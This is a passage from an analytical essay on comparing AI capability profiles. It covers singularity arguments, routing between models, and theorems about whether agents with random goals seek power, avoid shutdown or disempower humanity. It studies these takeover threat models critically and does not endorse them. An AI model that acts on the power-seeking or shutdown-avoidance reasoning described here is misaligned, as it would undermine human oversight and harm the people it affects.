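H then rises too if G *loosely tracks* it, meaning that for every level of H, some level of G guarantees it. This requirement is weak because it allows H to rise very slowly. Chalmers weakens it further by requiring this relation in only one type of system, and by allowing G to track the ability to build systems with H instead of H itself. For example, a brilliant programmer may be bad at chemistry but able to write a program that is good at it.

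The argument never compares G with H or adds up different capacities, so Kelly's objection does not defeat it. But it depends heavily on how G is measured. Loose tracking depends only on the order of the scores, as long as they have no upper limit, while self-amplification depends on their ratios. If G were recorded as its base-2 logarithm, each generation would add 0.14 to the score instead of multiplying it, and 49 generations would add only 6.7. Chalmers notes this problem and answers that the measure has to agree well enough with our intuitions for the result to be meaningful.

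Chalmers lists several ways the intelligence explosion could fail to happen. G might have an upper limit, run into diminishing returns, or not correlate with the capacities that matter. People or the systems themselves might also decide against building successors, which he considers the most likely obstacle. Language models provide mixed evidence on whether G correlates with other capacities. GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 were uneven, and Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has lagged behind capability.

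In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept, but disputes the assumptions about growth. His reasons apply equally to any other choice of G.

- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014.
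- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest can't speed up, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast.
- Physical limits end rapid growth. Some transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

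Thorstad adds that the hypothesis is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, which he doesn't find in Chalmers. To support proportionate growth, Chalmers says that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, while the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important is large. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were available. He thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. It is also unclear whether the machines Turing designed could design anything.

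The objection to Chalmers's evidence seems right, because an early success doesn't show that growth will continue for 49 generations. If the first gain were 10 per cent and each later gain were half the one before, G would never rise by more than about 21 per cent in total.

Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible performance measure that shows consistent exponential growth. That point is weaker now, because METR's task horizons are a candidate. But the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 was much smaller at a success rate of 80 per cent than at 50. The horizons also don't show how fast a system could improve itself, because people and large computing budgets contributed to all of this progress.

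*Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, presents the singularity hypothesis as the basis of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that AI is an existential threat. If so, doubts about explosive growth weaken that argument. But a system could reach a danger region with much less growth. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but rapid, safety-relevant gains from self-improvement as credible.

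Whether System C enters the region depends on how its horizon grows. It already has the breadth for the reach entrance, but its horizon is 4 hours and it needs 6. If its horizon grew by 10 per cent with each generation, it would enter at the fifth generation, with 6.4 hours. If the first gain were 10 per cent and each later gain were half the one before, its horizon would never reach 5 hours. A developer therefore needs to know whether returns are diminishing even if an explosion is impossible.

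### Combining systems

Kelly concedes that machines as a class can outdo a person physically, although no single machine can. That concession matters if someone can operate the whole class as one system. His list of possible minds that could surpass ours in some way includes a global one made of "millions of dumb minds in concert".

The simplest combination is a *router*, a program that sends each task to the system best suited to it. Suppose again that A's five environments are among B's 60. The router sends short tasks in those five to A and all other tasks to B. Assume that it never sends a task to the wrong system, uses no energy itself and receives the same number of tasks from each of the 60 environments.

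| | Strength | Breadth | Horizon | Robustness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better score of A and B | 40 | 60 | 8 | 60 | 8 |
| Router | 21.7 | 60 | 8 | 57.5 | 4.2 |
| B alone | 20 | 60 | 8 | 60 | 4 |

The router gets the better of the two systems' scores on breadth and horizon, because it can use whichever system can do the job. Strength, robustness and efficiency are averages over many tasks, and 55 of every 60 tasks go to B, so the router scores close to B on these dimensions. A is more fragile than B, which pulls the router's robustness below B's 60 and makes the router and B incomparable. If the router could detect A's failures in time and pass those tasks to B, its robustness would return to 60 and it would dominate B.

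The router is also incomparable with A, although it can do everything that A can do. Its average strength of 21.7 bits is too low for the precision entrance, but in A's five environments it still has 40 bits and completes 8 tasks per kWh. Anyone who tested only the averages would wrongly conclude that adding B had closed off one route to the harm. To avoid this mistake, a tester should apply the pass marks to each group of environments separately and count a system as dangerous if it meets them in any group.

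A router never gets the better score on every dimension within a single task. If a harm required 35 bits of strength in each of 50 environments, neither A nor B nor the router could cause it, although the top row of the table makes this look possible.

Systems that divide up a task can do more together than separately. Suppose one system works in 55 environments but plans only 3 hours ahead, while another plans 7 hours ahead but works in only 10 environments. Neither is in the region. Together they enter it through the reach entrance if the planner can break a long job into three-hour pieces for the other system to carry out, but not if the planner understands only its own 10 environments. Testing the systems separately can't show which is true, so combinations need to be tested too.

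Teams can also be worse than their members. If a job needs both A and B to finish their parts and disturbances affect them independently, the team withstands only 18 per cent (0.3 × 0.6) of cases in which both are disturbed. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks also applies. A is twice as efficient as B, but it takes only 5 of every 60 tasks, so the router is only 4 per cent more efficient than B.

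Published scores give a rough idea of what routing between real models could gain. On the Artificial Analysis index, sending Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt to GPT-6 Astra instead of Claude Opus 5.5 would add about 0.6 and 1.1 points respectively to Opus 5.5's 58, if we ignore the different effort settings on CritPt. This assumes that the router always picks the better model and that Astra's leads are real, which is doubtful for Terminal-Bench-Science. A router could gain more by choosing a model for each question, but we can't tell how much from whole-benchmark averages.

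### Claims that need a ranking

Given only their profiles, "A is riskier than B" has no clear meaning. Both can shut down the hospital's network. If a harm can be caused only through precision, A is dangerous and B is not, and the reverse is true if it can be caused only through reach.

We can give the claim a meaning by estimating the chance and the cost of each harm. Suppose that A has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing damage worth $500 million, and B a 1 in 20 chance of causing damage worth $60 million. A's expected damage is $5 million a year and B's is $3 million, so A is riskier. If B's chance is really 1 in 10, its expected damage is $6 million and the order reverses. These amounts can be added because they share a unit, unlike bits and hours. The ranking then depends on the estimates for each harm and on putting a price on harms such as deaths, which many people would refuse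 to do.

"More optimization power means more risk" is true of B and C if every harm has an upward-closed region, because B can then cause every harm that C can. The claim fails when power is a single score. If power is strength, D is more powerful than B by 26 bits to 20, but only B is in the danger region. If power is the sum of the scores after dividing each by the best in the group, C is more powerful than A by 2.96 to 2.83, but only A is in the danger region. The quantilizer bound doesn't support the claim either, because the upper limit on cost can rise with strength while the actual cost stays the same.

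A developer can't conclude that its other systems are safe just because its most capable one has passed every test. Unless the tested system dominates the others, each non-dominated system needs its own tests. CITP also predicts that machines will surpass people gradually, on more and more dimensions, so a safety plan that waits for "human-level AI" could start too late to prevent a harm that requires only precision.

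## Power-seeking arguments when power is only partly ordered

According to a well-known argument about AI risk, agents with almost any goal will try to gain power, because power helps with almost any goal. In this argument, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of results. This definition ranks the options open to an agent, not optimizers, so it can't be used to judge whether system A is more powerful than system B. Like Pareto dominance, it leaves many pairs of options unranked, so the argument is little help in predicting which of two unranked options an agent will choose.

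### The argument from most goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the underlying idea *instrumental convergence*. Some means, such as survival and resources, would be useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent has to survive whether its goal is to fetch coffee or make paperclips. Later writers often treat these means as forms of power.

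Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the argument from power-seeking to catastrophe starts from the claim that most goals favour power, and needs two more premises. The first is that developers will find it hard to be confident, before deployment, that training has removed the tendency to seek power. The second is that an agent with superhuman abilities that wants power would be very dangerous. Tarsney examines only the starting claim. Even if it is true, we can predict that an agent will take the option with more power only when one of its options gives more power than the others.

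### Lotteries and random goals

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a *decision tree*. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes. A *strategy* specifies what the agent does at each choice, which may include choosing at random. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each outcome. We can therefore describe a situation by the set of lotteries available in it.

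Suppose an agent's journey can end in Rome, Oslo or Cairo. A ticket to Rome offers one lottery, Rome for certain. A voucher for Rome or Oslo offers either city for certain and any lottery between the two.

The agent maximizes expected utility, but we don't know which outcomes it values. Tarsney represents this ignorance by drawing its utilities at random from a distribution that meets three conditions:

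- Swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probability unchanged, so the distribution favours no outcome.
- Every region of possible utilities that has any volume has a positive probability, so no kind of goal is excluded in advance.
- The chance that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

A *random agent* has goals drawn in this way and chooses at random when options tie. A result counts only if it holds for all of the many distributions that meet the conditions. A ranking of situations is *weakly convergent* if, for any two situations, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is *strictly convergent* if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely convergent* if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

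### Four definitions of power

Tarsney gives four definitions of when one situation gives more power than another.

| Definition | The first situation gives more power if | A random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers all the second's lotteries and others too | is more likely to choose it, but not certain to |
| Interiority | the second's lotteries all lie strictly inside the first's set | chooses it with probability 1 |
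| Inclusion after relabelling | it includes the second's lotteries once we swap the names of some outcomes | is at least as likely to choose it |
| Interiority after relabelling | the second's lotteries lie strictly inside its set after such a swap | is more likely to choose it, but not certain to |

A voucher for either Rome or Oslo gives more power by inclusion than a ticket to Rome, because it offers everything the ticket does and one more option. An agent that prefers Oslo takes the voucher, while one that prefers Rome is indifferent between the two and tosses a coin. If the agent is equally likely to prefer either city and never values them equally, it takes the voucher with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The general proof is similar. Extra lotteries never lower the best expected utility available, and they raise it for a set of goals that has positive probability.

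Interiority means the agent could shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, and the resulting lottery would still be available. For example, one travel agency sends the agent to a city at random, with a chance of 1/3 for each of three cities. Another lets it raise one city's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all three cities prefers the second agency and will take some risk to use it. With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the second agency is worth 0.625 and the first 0.5, so the agent would accept up to a 20 per cent chance of being sent straight to its least favourite city in order to use the second agency.

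If we don't know an agent's goals, its power shouldn't depend on which particular outcomes it can reach, so the last two definitions allow relabelling. The voucher doesn't include a ticket to Cairo, but it would if we swapped the names of Cairo and Rome. A random agent then prefers the voucher two times in three, again ignoring ties.

More power in this sense doesn't always make an option more likely, as Tarsney shows with an example like this one:

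| Option | Chance of Rome | Chance of Oslo | Chance of Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Go down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Go down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap Rome and Oslo, the lottery for going up becomes one of the two for going down, so going down gives more power. But all three lotteries give Cairo the same chance. An agent that prefers Rome goes up and one that prefers Oslo goes down, so the two choices are equally likely. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway.

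Interiority after relabelling prevents such ties, but the advantage can be small. Suppose one option gives Rome a chance of 80 per cent and Oslo and Cairo 10 per cent each. The other gives Oslo 80 per cent and Rome and Cairo 10 per cent each, but lets the agent move 5 percentage points from any city to any other. An agent that is nearly indifferent between Rome and Oslo but has strong feelings about Cairo will choose the second option for the adjustment. If the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the adjustment raises the chance that the agent chooses the second option from 50 to about 52 per cent. Tarsney leaves such calculations to future work because they need a specific distribution.

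Survival roughly fits the inclusion definition, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. Free information fits too, since the agent can ignore it. Money and energy fit interiority only if we assume that they help with every goal, which Tarsney admits is an idealization. He also accepts that real options usually open some possibilities and close others, so inclusion and interiority rarely rank them.

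### Two options that power cannot rank

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations can be even weakly convergent. Suppose there are five outcomes, and the agent can either remove any one of them, leaving the others with a probability of 1/4 each, or raise the probability of any one to 3/7, leaving the others with 1/7 each. The table gives the best expected utility for two kinds of agent, where good outcomes have a utility of 1 and bad ones 0.

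| Option | Only one outcome is bad | Only one outcome is good |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one outcome | 1 | 1/4 |
| Raise one outcome to 3/7 | 6/7 | 3/7 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome removes it, and an agent that likes only one outcome raises its chance. If a distribution puts all its probability on goals of the first kind, a random agent is certain to remove an outcome, and if it puts all its probability on goals of the second kind, the agent is certain to raise the chance of one. Neither distribution meets the condition that every region has positive probability, but distributions that do can be arbitrarily close to either.

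A complete ranking must place one option at least as high as the other. Whichever one that is, some permitted distribution makes a random agent almost certain to choose the other. A tie doesn't help, because it would require the agent to be equally likely to choose either option under every distribution.

None of the four definitions ranks this pair. Raising an outcome never lowers any other outcome's chance below 1/7, and removing one never raises any chance above 1/4, so neither set includes the other. Relabelling doesn't help because it leaves both sets unchanged.

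We could still define a single score, and Tarsney considers one that averages, over every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability that the agent can give the set. Raising an outcome scores 0.63 and removing one scores 0.62, but an agent with only one bad outcome will still remove that outcome.

A specific distribution over goals allows a prediction. If the five utilities are independent and uniform, for example, the agent raises an outcome about 62 per cent of the time. The distribution has the same role as weights over dimensions, and a different distribution can reverse the prediction.

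### Near-absolute power

The incompleteness of the power ordering matters less for an agent that could achieve *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for an expected utility maximizer, whatever its goals. For example, with five outcomes, absolute power is worth 1 both to the agent that finds only one outcome bad and to the agent that finds only one outcome good.

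Absolute power is probably unattainable, but expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose an agent could give any one outcome a 96 per cent chance and each of the others 1 per cent. If only one outcome were good, its expected utility would be 0.96 instead of 3/7. If only one were bad, its expected utility would be 0.99, slightly less than the 1 it would get by removing that outcome. As Tarsney says, power may not tempt an agent that already has very good prospects or would have to give up a lot to gain it.

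Not knowing an agent's goals is a reason to predict that it will seek power mainly if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If many strong competitors surround it, seeking power is risky and closes off other options, so the argument may be little help in predicting what it will do. Anyone who uses this argument for AI risk therefore also has to argue that an AI agent could get that far ahead of people and other systems.

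More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. Each would accept anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and don't defer to one another, but Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means disempowering others.

### Most reward functions

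The best-known earlier results come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which studies reinforcement learning agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. It defines a state's POWER as the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of how well the best policy does from that state on. POWER is a number, so it ranks all states, but the ranking depends on the distribution. If the distribution contains only a goal that rewards shutdown, the shutdown state has the most POWER.

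To get results that don't depend on one distribution over reward functions, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" takes any reward function and swaps its rewards between states in every possible way. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever function we start with, at least as many of the resulting versions support the claim as oppose it.

Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. If the four rewards differ, shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of the ways to assign them to the states, so avoiding it is better in the other three quarters. Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of these assignments in a small environment of this kind. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised this bound to three quarters.

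These theorems apply when one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another, so they resemble Tarsney's inclusion after relabelling. The main difference is that Turner and colleagues assume the agent maximizes rewards collected over time, while Tarsney allows any utilities over final outcomes. Voting leaves the same pairs of options unranked. If only the final outcome matters, every version of a goal with one bad outcome votes for removing an outcome or abstains, and every version of a goal with one good outcome votes for raising one or abstains, so neither option wins for all reward functions.

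An action that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal, either. In one of their environments, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, because going through the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

Turner and colleagues note that their theorems cover optimal policies, while learned policies are rarely optimal. They also note that the theorems don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others.

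### Gallow's objections

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow reach many goals, but trying to become one would take too much time and might fail. In Tarsney's framework, such demands on time and risks of failure can mean that the option with more power no longer includes the other option's lotteries, which may leave the two unranked. Gallow's objection and Tarsney's incompleteness result therefore limit the power-seeking argument in much the same way.

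Gallow also warns that some definitions make the value of power trivial, since power gained without sacrifice is useful only in the sense that birthday candles gained without sacrifice are. Tarsney replies that simple results can still matter. For example, if an option is better by interiority, an agent will take some risk to get it.

In Gallow's model, the agent's desires for different possible worlds are independent, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same average. A random agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two single actions. This doesn't contradict Tarsney, because a single action gives a single lottery, and neither of two different lotteries can include the other. When an action leads to further choices, Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping those choices open. If a random agent can either take today's prize or wait and choose one of four later ones,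 it will wait with probability 4/5, all else being equal.

The two approaches differ more over what counts as an outcome. Gallow argues that real agents may care how they reach a result. Rome by ticket and Rome by voucher are then different outcomes, so the voucher includes the ticket only after the outcomes are relabelled. If the utilities are independent and follow the same distribution, the voucher's chance of being chosen falls from 3/4 to 2/3. The more powerful option still has an advantage, but only under a definition that guarantees no more than even odds.

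A bias toward having more choices can also work against survival. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death and face the same choice again if it survives. Suppose the game has at most ten rounds and the agent is equally likely to adopt any complete plan. Only one of the 11 plans starts with the safe option, so the agent will probably play.

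The weakest part of Gallow's model is its assumption that desires are independent, since an agent will probably value similar worlds similarly. Gallow has reasonably asked critics which distribution they would use instead, and Tarsney's incompleteness result shows that the answer can change the prediction. Gallow finds that agents with random desires tend to preserve those desires, as Bostrom predicted, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this.

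### Thorstad's objections

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the risk argument must show that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

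He has three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. First, they are mainly about avoiding shutdown, which would help explain why an agent already trying to disempower humanity is hard to stop, but doesn't show that agents will try. An agent that puts itself in a better position to save the whales is also seeking power in Turner and colleagues' sense. Tarsney's point about near-absolute power fills part of this gap, because control over nearly every outcome would include control over humanity's future, but it doesn't show that the agent would use that control to harm people.

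Thorstad's second objection adds a large region called Dreamland, which an agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. Suppose an agent could settle in any of 96 states in Dreamland or four outside it, and a reward function gives each state a different reward. Then 96 per cent of the ways of rearranging those rewards among the states would favour Dreamland. If counting states predicts behaviour, developers could make agents harmless by building a Dreamland. But if agents would see Dreamland's states as practically the same, we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

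A defender can reply that states should count separately only if an agent might value them differently. This seems right, but it makes the theorems depend on how we divide the future into outcomes, much as a count of leads depends on how a tester divides the dimensions. Tarsney's definitions with relabelling have the same weakness. Plain inclusion doesn't have it, because Dreamland's lotteries don't include those of the states outside it, however many states Dreamland has.

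The third objection is that swapping an agent's values tells us little about the agent. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Half of the ways to assign these two values to the two acts favour robbery. If we add blackmail and murder as options, only a quarter of the assignments favour helping, but he is no more likely to harm her. His values came from his upbringing, not from a random draw, and he expects training to shape the values of capable AI systems in a similar way.

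This is the strongest of the three objections, because going from "most goals" to "this agent" requires a claim about how agents get their goals. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI agents will be anything like random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

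The dispute then depends on how reliable training is. Thorstad points out that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research when he asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a far more capable agent would do.

### From options to optimizers

Under Tarsney's inclusion relation, one situation ranks at least as high as another exactly when it offers every lottery the other offers. This is equivalent to Pareto dominance with one dimension for each possible goal, where a situation's score on each dimension is the best expected utility available there for that goal.

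We can compare optimizers in a similar way by putting them in the same situation and asking what each can bring about. Turner and colleagues take a step toward this by measuring power relative to the policies an agent can actually find. Some policy would pick the winning lottery ticket, but a person who can't find that policy doesn't have the power to win. In their example, the agent can end in any of five final states, with rewards that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The average reward is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that knows how to reach three of the states, and 5/6 for one that can reach all five.

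The last agent can do everything the second can, so we can rank them without knowing their goals. We can't rank the hypothetical systems A and B this way, because each can get results that the other can't.

Tarsney's predictions about random agents don't carry over directly, because optimizers don't normally choose which optimizer to be. An agent that can modify itself or build a successor is an exception. If such an agent had to choose between becoming like A and becoming like B, it would choose A if it had one very precise goal in A's environments, and B if it needed passable results in many environments. We couldn't predict its choice from a ranking of A and B by power without knowing its goal.
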